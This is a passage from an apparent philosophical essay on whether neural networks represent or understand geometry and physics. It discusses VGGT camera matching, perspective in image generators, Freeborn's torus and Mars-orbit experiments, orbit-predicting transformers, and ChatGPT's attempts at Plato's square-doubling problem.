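Traditional programs have to find a match before they can use it. To see what VGGT does when a match is hidden, Bratulić and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with white squares. About half of the heads that had matched the hidden patches still attended to the right place, and the error in the epipolar geometry rose only slightly. The traditional methods did clearly worse. However, the researchers gave the eight-point calculation every match the matching programs found, including bad ones, and some of those programs also work poorly on plain computer-generated surfaces.

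Bratulić and colleagues call the matches to blank patches hallucinations and consider them undesirable in a program meant for reconstruction. They suspect that VGGT fills the gap using what it learned from similar scenes. But it could also use the parts of the scene that are still visible. If it has already matched the visible parts of a table edge on both sides of a white square, the hidden part must be roughly in between, and anyone who understood the geometry would look there too. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

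In another test, they arranged identical bottles or vases in a circle. When the lighting cast shadows that made the arrangement lopsided, VGGT could use the shadows to distinguish the objects, but the traditional methods couldn't. With symmetrical lighting every method failed, as it should, because nothing in the pictures distinguished one object from another.

VGGT also failed more often when the researchers put neon or rainbow-coloured light on one of the two views, but it did well when they changed both views in the same way. Bratulić and colleagues point out that the laws of geometry don't depend on what a network saw in training, so a network that used them should keep working in unfamiliar conditions. That is reasonable, but coloured light is a poor test of it. The light makes it harder to recognise the same point in both views but doesn't affect what follows once the points are matched,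 so a network could fail this test even if it knew geometry.

### Harding's criteria applied to VGGT

Harding's three criteria for representation are information, use and possible misrepresentation. She includes the third because a researcher may want to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. One of her examples is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. To assess the suggestion that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb, we need to know what it means for the model to misrepresent a word's part of speech internally.

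Harding links each of the last two criteria to an intervention. To test for use, a researcher ablates only the information about the property. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher makes the activations indicate a wrong value, or corrects a wrong one, and checks whether the system's behaviour changes to match. Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

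VGGT's matches do well by this standard. The attention patterns carry information about which patches show the same point, and removing that information makes the result worse. The matches can also be wrong, as when a patch on one bottle attends to a different bottle and the estimated camera position becomes less accurate. The evidence for F is weaker, because the probes show that the camera token carries information about F, but the knockouts removed matches, not F. A better test would be to change the camera token so that the probe reads a different F, such as one for a second camera on the left instead of the right, and see whether the rest of the reconstruction changes to match.

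Harding's criteria are relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. For VGGT, the relativity seems helpful, because the late attention across photographs is essential for estimating camera positions but nearly irrelevant to estimating the shapes of surfaces. Asking what this attention represents without mentioning a task would hide that difference.

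Meeting the criteria would still not amount to belief, which most accounts of propositional knowledge require. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds that beliefs should be coherent with one another, and finds that linguistic properties in general have no counterpart to this condition. Geometry does have one. For three photographs, the rotation from the first camera to the second, followed by the rotation from the second to the third, must equal the rotation from the first to the third. VGGT's outputs for depth, points and cameras should also agree. A network that detected and corrected disagreements among its outputs would have a better claim to believe something about the scene than one whose outputs merely happened to agree.

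Even then, it would believe something only about these particular cameras. F is different for each pair of photographs, and to represent it is to represent how two cameras were placed. Matching points lie on epipolar lines whatever the cameras and the scene, but nothing in the experiments suggests that VGGT represents this general truth. Its outputs may still conform to the law in every case, much as the crab's reaches conform to trigonometry.

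### Perspective in generated pictures

Image generators have the opposite task, producing a picture from a description. The picture need not match any real scene, but it can still be geometrically impossible. For example, suppose two rails run straight ahead on the ground, 1 m below a camera and 1 m to its left and right. They appear at (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) at a distance of 2 m, and at (−0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) at 10 m. As the distance grows, the rails and all lines parallel to them approach (0, 0), which is called their vanishing point. If the parallel edges of a straight street converge on several different points, no ordinary camera could have taken the picture.

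Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* that the image generators of the time "don't know projective geometry", adding "for now". They tested four, including Stable Diffusion XL. To exclude giveaways such as odd textures, they kept only images that an ordinary detector couldn't reliably classify as real or generated. Then they trained three new detectors on geometric information alone: one on the straight lines in each image, one on a map of its perspective, and one on the outlines of objects and their shadows. The detectors scored from 0.72 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

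The generated images clearly differed from real ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean they contained mistakes, since a generator that drew flawless perspective from the same camera height every time would also be easy to detect. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) gave more direct evidence of mistakes. It showed buildings drawn by DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 in which parallel edges did not meet at a common vanishing point. These were selected examples from models that are now old.

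A more recent model does much better. In *The Camera Inside the Editor*, Rückerl (2026) asked image editors, which alter photographs according to written instructions, to cover the floor with a checkerboard. The tile edges drawn by Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 pointed to their vanishing points with a typical error of 0.26 degrees, compared with 0.11 for a correctly computed board. The figure leaves out lines that missed by more than 1.5 degrees, but other measurements support it. Across 120 computer-generated views, the camera's upward or downward tilt, as implied by the board, was typically within 0.8 degrees of the correct value, and its focal length within 6%. In two of the scenes, replacing the floor with featureless grey made no measurable difference, so the editor wasn't just following the lines of the existing floorboards.

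The same editor couldn't point out the geometry it had drawn. When Rückerl asked for the horizon, it drew a level line across the middle of the picture regardless of where the true horizon was, even after he explained the geometry in the prompt. When he asked for a vanishing point, it put a dot further from the nearest true one than the centre of the picture was. The editor is the reverse of Ryle's bad chess player, who could recite the maxims but not play by them. This is good evidence that it has know-how but can't state or even indicate what that know-how depends on, although Rückerl claims only that the explicit tasks he tried did not reveal the knowledge.

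Qwen's know-how is also biased towards a level camera with a lens of about 30 mm, which is roughly the camera it implies when it starts from a blank image. When the camera was tilted sideways by 12 degrees, Qwen drew the board as if the tilt were 8.5 degrees, and when the lens was 85 mm, it drew a board that suited a lens of about 58 mm. Two other editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and LongCat-Image-Edit, had a much stronger bias in the same direction. A person who knew the rules of perspective could make such a mistake by misjudging the lens. Qwen's board is nearly perfect for a slightly wrong camera, so the error seems to lie in estimating the camera and not in drawing the perspective.

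An image generator might still get perspective right by making each part of a picture fit the parts next to it. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?*, removed that help by asking five current generators to draw a scene as scattered, rotated jigsaw pieces. All five drew the scenes well as whole pictures, but none could draw pieces that would fit back together. Many people who can draw in perspective would also struggle to draw nine interlocking pieces, so the failure is better evidence of trouble planning a picture across gaps than of trouble with projective geometry.

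### When the camera moves

The constraint between two photographs also applies to video, because two frames of a motionless scene are two views of it. *Learning to Correct Geometry in Generated Videos* (2026) reports that recent video generators still bend rigid structures and shift the layout of a scene when the camera moves a long way. The researchers attribute this to the training data. Most motion in online video comes from people and objects in front of a nearly still camera, so a model can learn to account for a changing view by deforming rigid structures. They trained a second model to repair the videos, but on one test it reduced the error after a full turn of the camera only from 184 to 169.

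In *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025) used the epipolar constraint to train Wan 2.1, a small open model. They had the model make several videos from the same prompt. An ordinary program matched points between frames, solved for F, and measured how far the points were from their epipolar lines. They then trained the model to favour the more consistent video in each pair. They had to add a penalty for stillness, because a video in which nothing moves satisfies the constraint perfectly. Epipolar error fell by 31%, and the proportion of videos that people rated as consistent rose from 54% to 72%.

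The improved model's videos follow the law more closely, but the model received only pairs of videos and which of each pair to prefer, not F or the formula. The formula was in the scoring program, and the people who put it there knew why it was true.

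## A learned torus and the orbit of Mars

In the video experiment, the epipolar formula was in a scoring program outside the model. Other researchers count a separate program or formula as part of the system that understands, which makes it harder to tell what the network itself contributes. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) takes this approach in two experiments, one on the surface of a torus and one on the orbit of Mars.

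### Four conditions for understanding

Freeborn, a philosopher, wants an account of understanding that could apply to people, machines and organisations. On his account, a system understands a property of a target if it meets four conditions. Part of the system must be an adequate model of the target. The model must track the property without merely memorising examples. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, must connect the model to the target. And the system must be able to use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

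One of his examples is a physics student who wants to know how many nuclei will be left in a radioactive sample at a given time. Her model is an equation in which the rate of decay is proportional to the number left. The bridge principles are that the time in the equation is the time on the laboratory clock, and that a measured half-life sets the rate. If she starts with 1,000 nuclei, she can work out that about 250 will be left after two half-lives, even if nobody has ever counted them.

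For a network, the bridge principles include the steps that turn things in the world into input numbers and outputs into predictions. These steps make the numbers about something, which the quarter-turn layer's numbers weren't by themselves. Freeborn therefore usually attributes understanding to the network together with these steps. He requires the steps to be fixed in advance and to run automatically, because otherwise an outside helper could be supplying the understanding.

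Understanding comes in degrees on this account. A model that grows with every new example, as a lookup table does, ranks lowest. A better model is compact, and its predictions stay correct when irrelevant details change. Kepler understood planetary orbits better than Tycho Brahe, whose observations he used, because he could derive the planets' positions from an ellipse. Newton understood them better still, because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

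Freeborn calls the account deliberately thin. It doesn't require consciousness, language or the ability to explain anything. A motor-driven version of the wheel with 113 notches would seem to satisfy it, as it did Beckmann and Queloz's conditions. The account is still useful for asking which part of a system does what.

### A surface with one hole

A torus is the surface of a ring doughnut. Freeborn described one with a formula that gives a number for every point in space:

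F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.49

F is zero on the surface, negative inside the dough and positive everywhere else, including in the hole. At (2.7, 0, 0), on the outer rim, F is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. At (2, 0, 0), in the middle of the dough, it is −0.49. At (0, 0, 0), in the middle of the hole, it is 3.51.

He calculated F at 262,144 points on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid and trained a network with 4,481 parameters to predict F from a point's coordinates. The training data included no explicit description of holes. The points where the trained network outputs zero also form a surface. The real torus is smooth, but this surface is made of many flat pieces because this type of network can only join flat pieces together. The pieces still form one closed surface with a single hole.

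A separate program established this by finding where the network's output crossed zero, covering that surface with triangles, and calculating its Euler characteristic, which is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so its Euler characteristic is 2. A square picture frame with mitred joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so its Euler characteristic is 0. For a closed surface in one piece, subtracting the Euler characteristic from 2 and halving the result gives the genus, or number of holes, which is 0 for the cube and 1 for the frame. The network's surface had an Euler characteristic of 0, so its genus was 1.

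Freeborn considers this a real achievement because the network learned only from values at separate points, while a hole is a feature of the whole surface. But a network that is accurate at each point can hardly get the hole wrong. To fill the hole, it would have to output zero or less somewhere on the axis through the hole, where the correct value is never below 3.51. To break the ring, it would have to output zero or more somewhere on the circle that runs through the middle of the tube, where the correct value is −0.49.

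A lookup table could pass the same test, because the triangle program would also find one hole if we gave it the 262,144 training values directly. The network is more compact than the table, with about one parameter for every 58 training values. The formula is far more compact still, since we only have to choose the radius of the ring, 2, and the radius of the dough, 0.7.

### Where the system ends

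Whether the network understands that the torus has a hole depends on whether the hole-counting program is part of the system, and Freeborn gives two answers. In his main text, the system consists of the network and a fixed program that extracts the surface and calculates its topology. He says the same in one footnote, adding that the system as a whole works out the number of holes. In another footnote, he calls the surface-extracting part of the program a tool of the human investigator and places it outside the system.

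The two answers lead to different results because of Freeborn's fourth condition. He explains that an analysis performed only by an investigator after training can be evidence of what a network contains, but is not something the network itself can do. If the program is the investigator's tool, the network never works out how many holes there are. It can only output a number for a point, and the sign of that number shows whether the point is inside or outside. By Freeborn's standard, the network then understands which points are inside the torus, but only the investigator knows that the torus has a hole.

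If the program is part of the system, the system outputs the number of holes and passes. But then most of the topology is in the program. The same program would report no holes for a sphere and two for a doughnut shaped like a figure eight, without any training. The network contributes the shape of one particular torus and would need retraining for any other. Whoever wrote the program also knew how the Euler characteristic relates to holes, a relationship that neither the program nor the network can explain.

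We could try to settle the matter with the rule that extra steps must be fixed in advance and run automatically. A script that starts the hole-counting program whenever training ends would satisfy this rule. Nothing in the network would change, but the system would now understand something that only the investigator had understood before. This is a strange way to acquire understanding, though a normal way to acquire an ability, as when a car can tow a caravan once someone has fitted a tow bar. Freeborn's conditions may therefore describe something closer to know-how than to what people usually call understanding.

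In discussing Searle's Chinese Room, Freeborn writes that the boundaries of the agent don't matter, so long as it contains a suitable model. In the torus case they do matter, because the model is the same wherever we draw them. It may be better to ask whether the system uses the property for anything. The torus network's outputs have a hole in them, but the network never uses that fact. Freeborn also treats the probes that read the board from Othello-GPT as investigators' tools, but in Othello-GPT the board state affects which moves the model predicts, with or without a probe.

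### Two machines for predicting Mars

The orbit of Mars raises a similar problem about what people supply before training. Freeborn imagines an inventor presenting Emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network while Kepler was studying Mars. He then runs the experiment on a computer with some of Brahe's data, including 12 occasions when Mars stood opposite the Sun in the sky and 10 further sets of angles for triangulation. The input is the number of days since the first observation, and the output is a pair of angles specifying where in the sky to look for Mars.

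One version fits a curve to each of the two angles, and training adjusts the curves until they pass close to Brahe's measurements. Freeborn reports that this version captures some real regularities, including the times when Mars appears to move backwards because the Earth is overtaking it. But it doesn't represent an orbit, the Sun, or how far away Mars is.

The other version begins with Kepler's geometry, in which Mars moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Training adjusts only a few numbers, such as the ellipse's orientation and how long Mars takes to go round it. For any date, the system calculates where the Earth and Mars are, subtracts one position from the other, and converts the result into the two angles. It learned a period of about 687.05 days and an eccentricity of about 0.096. The modern values are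 about 687 days and 0.093.

Eccentricity measures how far an ellipse is from being a circle, which has an eccentricity of 0. Mars's orbit has an eccentricity of 0.093, which makes it only about 0.4% narrower than it is long, so it would look circular on paper. The Sun is noticeably off-centre, however, so its distance from Mars varies between about 207 and 249 million kilometres.

Freeborn finds the result less impressive because the system selected numbers within a family of curves already known to be right, but adds that scientists also work with limited families of hypotheses, and that Kepler did not search through every possible curve. Freeborn concludes that the system's understanding is real but conditional on the assumptions it received.

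We can divide the credit more exactly by asking what different data would have changed. If Mars moved in a circle centred on the Sun, training would have brought the eccentricity close to 0. The data and the training therefore deserve credit for the finding that the orbit is off-centre, and by how much. If Mars moved on an egg-shaped path with one blunt end, the system would still have returned an ellipse, with larger errors. The credit for the ellipse belongs to Kepler, who discovered it, and to Freeborn, who built it into the system. The same is true of the equal-areas law and of the assumption that the planets go around the Sun.

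Kepler could also compare the ellipse with other curves and reject those that didn't fit. The network had no other curves to compare with the ellipse, so it was more like an assistant Kepler had asked to find the best values for his formula. Freeborn leaves open whether a more powerful network could manage without so much help.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A year earlier, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a much larger network that was given neither an ellipse nor a law of motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets and their star at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. In solar systems it hadn't seen, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times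 smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had gone from Kepler's kind of success to Newton's by looking at how it learned new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. A network that had organised what it had learned around these quantities should easily learn anything else that depends on them. They invented 100 such tasks and retrained the network on 100 examples of each. It often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

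They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The network received the correct forces for 1% of the positions in our own solar system and predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for the best-fitting formula to analyze the network's predicted forces. They ran it on five samples and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The network had probably not stored any such law. The program has to return some formula, and one like this suggests that no simple law fits the predictions. When they gave a simple prediction method the true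 masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

A light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path around a star, so nobody could work out such a planet's mass, or the force on it, from its positions alone. This may make the comparison seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the network two correct forces from each test system, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements around each other reveal both masses. The resulting formula was m₁/eʳ, which decreases with distance, but at the wrong rate, and leaves out one of the masses.

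In a small additional test, they gave five simulated orbits to the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given the correct force at 10 of the 450 positions in an orbit and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that Newton's law applied. Much more capable models have since replaced all three.

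### Fractured understanding

The five formulas illustrate what Freeborn calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. He thinks neural networks often understand things, but in fragments. Their internal quantities rarely match the natural variables of the subject, such as mass and distance, and one variable may be spread across many units and mixed with others. The networks tend to have many local rules instead of a few general principles, and some of these rules hold only in the training data. A small change in the input can then switch the network from one rule to another and produce a very different answer.

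He attributes this to training rewarding only low error. Training easily finds a patchwork of local rules, and once the errors are small, it does little to reorganise the network. He cites the adding network as an exception, which required both the weight-decay penalty and a simple rule that the network could represent.

The orbit network is a problem for this explanation, because Vafa and colleagues also used weight decay, and few subjects have a simpler rule than gravity. Either the weight decay was too weak, or something about the network made Newton's law hard to represent.

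Vafa and colleagues found similar fragments in networks that had learned Othello. When they retrained one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network seemed to represent little more of the board than it needed to choose a legal move. This weakens the claim that such networks understand the board as a whole, although the earlier interventions still show that they use information about individual squares.

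The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because Freeborn allows that some networks find general principles. An account of when they do would make the hypothesis more useful, and research on planetary orbits has begun to provide one.

### When a network finds Kepler and when it finds Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure partly to how the orbit network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. Using a simple probe on the trained network, Liu and colleagues could recover a bin's position only roughly, with a score of 0.86 where 1 is perfect. They argue that a network without an accurate map can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate forces. But the network's predictions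 were very accurate, so it must have had precise positions in some form, even if a simple probe couldn't recover them.

They avoided the problem by giving their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up as a network continued from its own predictions, and planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the networks much more stable.

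What the networks then learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the length, width and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.998, but scored only about 0.9 for the force. With two positions, a probe scored about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the networks that use 100 positions Keplerian, because they seem to fit a curve to the whole path and continue it, and the ones that use two Newtonian.

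A short calculation shows why predicting a planet's next position from its last two involves the force. Suppose the sun's pull at distance 1 is 1, in suitable units, and the time between positions is 0.2. A planet on a circular orbit was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If nothing pulled on it, it would move the same distance in the same direction and reach (1.020, 0.199). It actually reaches (0.980, 0.199). The difference is 0.04 towards the sun, which is the pull, 1, multiplied by the square of the time, 0.2². A network that predicts well from two positions therefore has to calculate something very close to the force, and a probe would be expected to find it.

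The Newtonian network also had an easier problem than the original one, because all the planets in this data orbit a sun of the same mass. If the mass varied, the network could work out a planet's speed from two positions, but it would need at least three to work out how strongly the sun was pulling the planet. So at most it learned how one sun's pull changes with distance, not how force depends on mass.

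Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs two, though they describe the limit as a minimal assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past. Freeborn similarly chose an ellipse because he knew that Kepler was right. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers using probes must know in advance what to look for. The evidence would be stronger if someone changed the force represented inside the network and the planet's predicted motion changed accordingly.

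The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. If reliable prediction were all that mattered, Kepler's method would count as the better understanding. Liu and colleagues value Newton's method more highly because they expect it to work in unfamiliar situations, though they present this as speculation. Freeborn ranks Newton higher because Newton could explain why the orbits are ellipses, but neither kind of network explains this.

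*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model that learned from simulated orbital positions and velocities without physical labels. Its developers matched frequencies inside the model to the sizes of the orbits and found that frequency varied as size to the power of −1.4991. Kepler's third law gives an exponent of −1.5, so a planet four times as far from its star takes eight times as long to go round. The match is very close, but a plain list of orbit sizes and periods would give the same exponent. As with the hole in the torus, the investigators, rather than the model, worked out the general fact.

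In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict a planet's positions while also training it to report the planet's angular momentum. They calculated the correct values of angular momentum from Newtonian mechanics. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is Kepler's equal-areas law in another form. The extra training improved the forecasts, even though the network didn't use its reports of angular momentum to make them. But across their experiments, getting better at reporting a physical quantity didn't always make long forecasts more reliable.

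### The objection that a network only fits curves

Some critics think all these networks lack understanding for a more basic reason. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, 2026) describes deep learning as "geometry without logic". A typical network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and uses a different weighted sum in each. With enough regions, it can approximate almost any continuous relation, so a close fit is no evidence that the network represents the causes of what it predicts. The network also lacks explicit assumptions, a measure of its uncertainty and definitions of its concepts.

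Le Mouël and colleagues illustrate this with an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring being pushed back and forth. A network learned to predict its movement while the pushing was regular. When the strength and rhythm of the pushing changed, the network's predictions drifted increasingly far from the real movement, although the law governing the oscillator was the same. They conclude that the network had learned a pattern in the data and not the mechanism. But at this stage the network was working from its own earlier predictions. If it had no other input, it could not have detected the change, and a physicist who knew the law but not the new pushing would have made wrong predictions too.

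Freeborn agrees that networks fit curves, but denies that this rules out understanding. He thinks understanding depends on whether the fitted function preserves the structure relevant to the property in question. For example, the torus network's surface is made of flat pieces and the real torus is smooth, but both have the same number of holes.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) give a stricter version of this test in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They study AI systems that control simple simulated machines, such as a cart with a pole balanced on it. Each system encodes what it observes as an internal state and uses a model to predict how that state will change. They call the model faithful if the internal state it predicts matches the one the system gets by encoding what it observes after the machine moves. Different states of the machine must also have different internal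 states.

None of the systems Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied succeeded by modelling its machine faithfully. Some performed well even though their internal predictions went wrong after a few steps. In one, TD-MPC2, they removed the parts that had learned which actions brought rewards and made it plan with its internal model alone. The versions that had learned from images then did much worse on two of the three tasks. A system with a poor model of the world can still get good results, which supports the critics. But the test also shows that a network's geometry can be right or wrong about its subject, so calling what the network does curve fitting doesn't settle whether it understands.

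The complaint about unstated assumptions is harder to answer. Le Mouël and colleagues limit it to present networks used as scientific models, and accept that these networks have hidden assumptions. In the torus network, no single parameter has to stand for the radius of the ring. In the Keplerian version of the Mars system, one number does stand for the eccentricity, but only because Freeborn gave it that role. A network that can't state its assumptions can still be credited with tacit knowledge, which by definition its owner can't state, but the complaint counts against crediting it with the kind of understanding Kepler had. An astronomer who assumes that everything in the solar system moves on an ellipse can say so, and can give up the assumption when an object from another star passes the Sun once and never returns, whereas the Keplerian version would keep fitting an ellipse to the object's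 path.

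## Plato's slave boy, ChatGPT and explaining one's own method

The astronomer can say what she assumes and why, but learners can often reach a right answer in geometry before they can explain why it is right. Plato describes such a learner in the *Meno*, a dialogue from about 385 BCE. Socrates questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry because he wants to show Meno, the boy's owner, that what we call learning is really remembering.

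### Doubling a square

Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet, which has an area of 4 square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says they would be twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that it contains four copies of the original and so has an area of 16. The right length must be between 2 and 4 feet, so the boy tries 3, but that gives an area of 9 instead of 8. Socrates asks again, adding that the boy can point to the line if he would rather not calculate, and the boy says he doesn't know. Socrates counts this as progress, because at the start the boy thought he knew.

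The offer to let him point matters because the length is √8 feet, or about 2.83, which no whole number or fraction equals exactly. But the line is easy to draw. Socrates puts four copies of the original square together to make a square with 4-foot sides, then draws a diagonal across each copy so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its copy into two equal triangles with an area of 2 square feet. The tilted square contains four of these triangles and the original contains two, so a square drawn on the original's diagonal has twice its area.

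Counting triangles proves that the tilted figure has the right area, but it doesn't prove that the figure is a square. Socrates gets the boy to agree only that its four sides are equal, which is also true of a diamond with two sharp corners. The missing step is to show that its corners are right angles. Each corner is at the midpoint of one of the large square's sides, and the triangles on either side of it take up 45 degrees each. A straight line makes 180 degrees, which leaves 90 for the corner.

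### True opinion and knowledge

Socrates concludes that the boy has true opinions about the diagonal but doesn't yet have knowledge. The questions have stirred these opinions up "as in a dream", and the boy would come to know the subject as well as anyone if people kept asking him the same things in different forms.

Later in the dialogue, Socrates explains what the boy still lacks. A man who has a true opinion about the road to Larissa, but has never been there, will guide travellers as well as someone who knows the way. But true opinions may not last. Socrates compares them to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which were said to run away unless tied down. In W. R. M. Lamb's translation of Plato (1924), an opinion becomes knowledge when someone ties it down "with causal reasoning". The version in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for a philosophy course, has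 "an account of the reason why". Counting the triangles gives such an account for the diagonal.

Socrates also draws a much more ambitious conclusion, that the boy's soul must have had the knowledge since before he was born, because nobody has ever taught him geometry. This depends on Socrates's claim that he has only asked questions and has taught the boy nothing, which is hard to accept. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, the boy gives 18 answers in the last part of the lesson. Eleven agree with what Socrates has just put to him, and one is "I do not understand." Of the other six, five are numbers and one identifies a line that Socrates has already drawn. The idea of using the diagonal came from Socrates. The researchers who looked for camera geometry in VGGT had a similar problem, because their probe may have done some of the geometry itself.

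The boy did contribute something. He worked out that three times three is nine, saw that this was not eight, and gave up his guess. He could also look at the drawing and check each step as Socrates proposed it. So although Socrates supplied the construction, the boy supplied at least some of the judgment that it works. We could find out how much by asking him equally leading questions that ended in a wrong answer, and seeing whether he objected. We could also test him on a different shape.

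### Putting the problem to ChatGPT

In a 2025 study, the mathematics education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides tried both of these tests on ChatGPT-4, now an old version, using Plato's problem. The University of Cambridge reports that they began by imitating Socrates's questions. ChatGPT gave an algebraic answer, which was to multiply the length of each side by √2. They tried to lead it into the boy's mistake of doubling the sides, but it didn't make it. They then complained that its answer was only an approximation, and it still used algebra. It described the square on the diagonal only after they said they were disappointed that it couldn't give an "elegant and exact" answer.

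The complaint was a little unfair, because 2 × √2 is exactly the length of the diagonal that Socrates drew. Only a decimal for √2 is approximate. ChatGPT had given the right length but did not explain how to construct it.

Next they asked it to double the area of a rectangle measuring 2 by 3 while keeping its proportions. It again multiplied the sides by √2. When they asked whether the solution with the diagonal could be adapted, it replied that the diagonal of a rectangle can't be used for this, and that no geometrical solution was available. It was right about the diagonal, which is about 3.61, while the new sides must be about 2.83 and 4.24. But there is a geometrical solution, as the mathematician Tony Phillips shows in a column for the American Mathematical Society, *Tony's Take October 2025*. We can draw one square on the short side and another on the long side, and use the diagonals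 of those squares as the sides of the new rectangle. Its area is 2√2 × 3√2, which is 12, twice the original 6.

Marco and Stylianides taught ChatGPT this construction and then asked about an equilateral triangle. ChatGPT again turned to algebra, but with further prompting it gave a correct geometrical answer, which was to draw a square on one side of the triangle and use the square's diagonal as the side of the new triangle. The university's announcement mentions the prompting but not the lesson about the rectangle, which makes ChatGPT's success sound more independent than it was.

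### Recalled and generated knowledge

Marco and Stylianides wanted to know whether ChatGPT was recalling knowledge or generating it from the experience of the conversation, and they concluded that it did both. Stylianides argues that a system that was only recalling would almost certainly have given Plato's solution straight away, especially since ChatGPT could describe the *Meno* in full when they asked about it. The argument isn't very convincing, because the rule about √2 is in many textbooks and ChatGPT could have recalled it just as easily.

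Marco argues from ChatGPT's false claim about the rectangle. He thinks there was only a "vanishingly small" chance that the claim came from what ChatGPT had stored, so it must have improvised. That seems likely. But knowledge has to be true, so a newly invented falsehood is at best evidence of an ability that could also produce knowledge. Phillips sees the same episode as a failure to recall, since ChatGPT apparently found no geometrical solution in its training data. He is more interested in the kind of mistake it made. ChatGPT had a construction that used the diagonal of a square and tried to repeat it with the diagonal of a rectangle, much as a child who has learned to add "-ed" to verbs says "bringed".

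The triangle is the best evidence for generated knowledge, and Phillips accepts it as a clear case. ChatGPT applied a method it had just learned to a shape its teachers hadn't shown it. By Socrates's standard, the boy still had to do this. An equilateral triangle is easier than the rectangle, though, because it requires only one new length.

One conversation is weak evidence, because the same chatbot can answer the same question differently another time. Marco and Stylianides warn against over-interpreting their results, since they couldn't see how the program produced its answers. They also had no record of its training data. Live Science's *Scientists asked ChatGPT to solve a math problem* reports that they thought Plato's solution was unlikely to be in that data, whereas the university says they expected ChatGPT to recognise the questions and repeat the famous answer. Without the training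 data, researchers can't easily tell a new idea from an old one they don't know.

Newer models provide stronger evidence. Nature reported in 2026 that a man named Price had got ChatGPT to solve one of the more than 1,000 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős collected. ChatGPT's strategy surprised specialists. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared it to a chess opening people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". If nobody had thought of using this strategy on the problem, ChatGPT can't have recalled the solution, though it may have recalled all the parts.

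### How language models add

A conversation shows only what a model writes. To find out how it gets its answers, researchers have to look inside it, and they have done this most thoroughly for addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three mid-sized models as they added whole numbers from 0 to 99. The most accurate, Llama 3.1-8B, got 98% of the sums right, and the other two got about 80%.

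Like the small network that adds modulo 113, all three models represent numbers on circles, even though they learned from ordinary text. The circles have 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions. On the circle with 10 positions, each step is 36 degrees, and numbers with the same last digit share a position. So 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with 100 positions, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4, which add up to 342, the position of 95.

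The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on all of these circles. The models also have a direction along which numbers increase, and the position along it can be used to distinguish 95 from 195. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily in one direction traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use this word for the whole arrangement.

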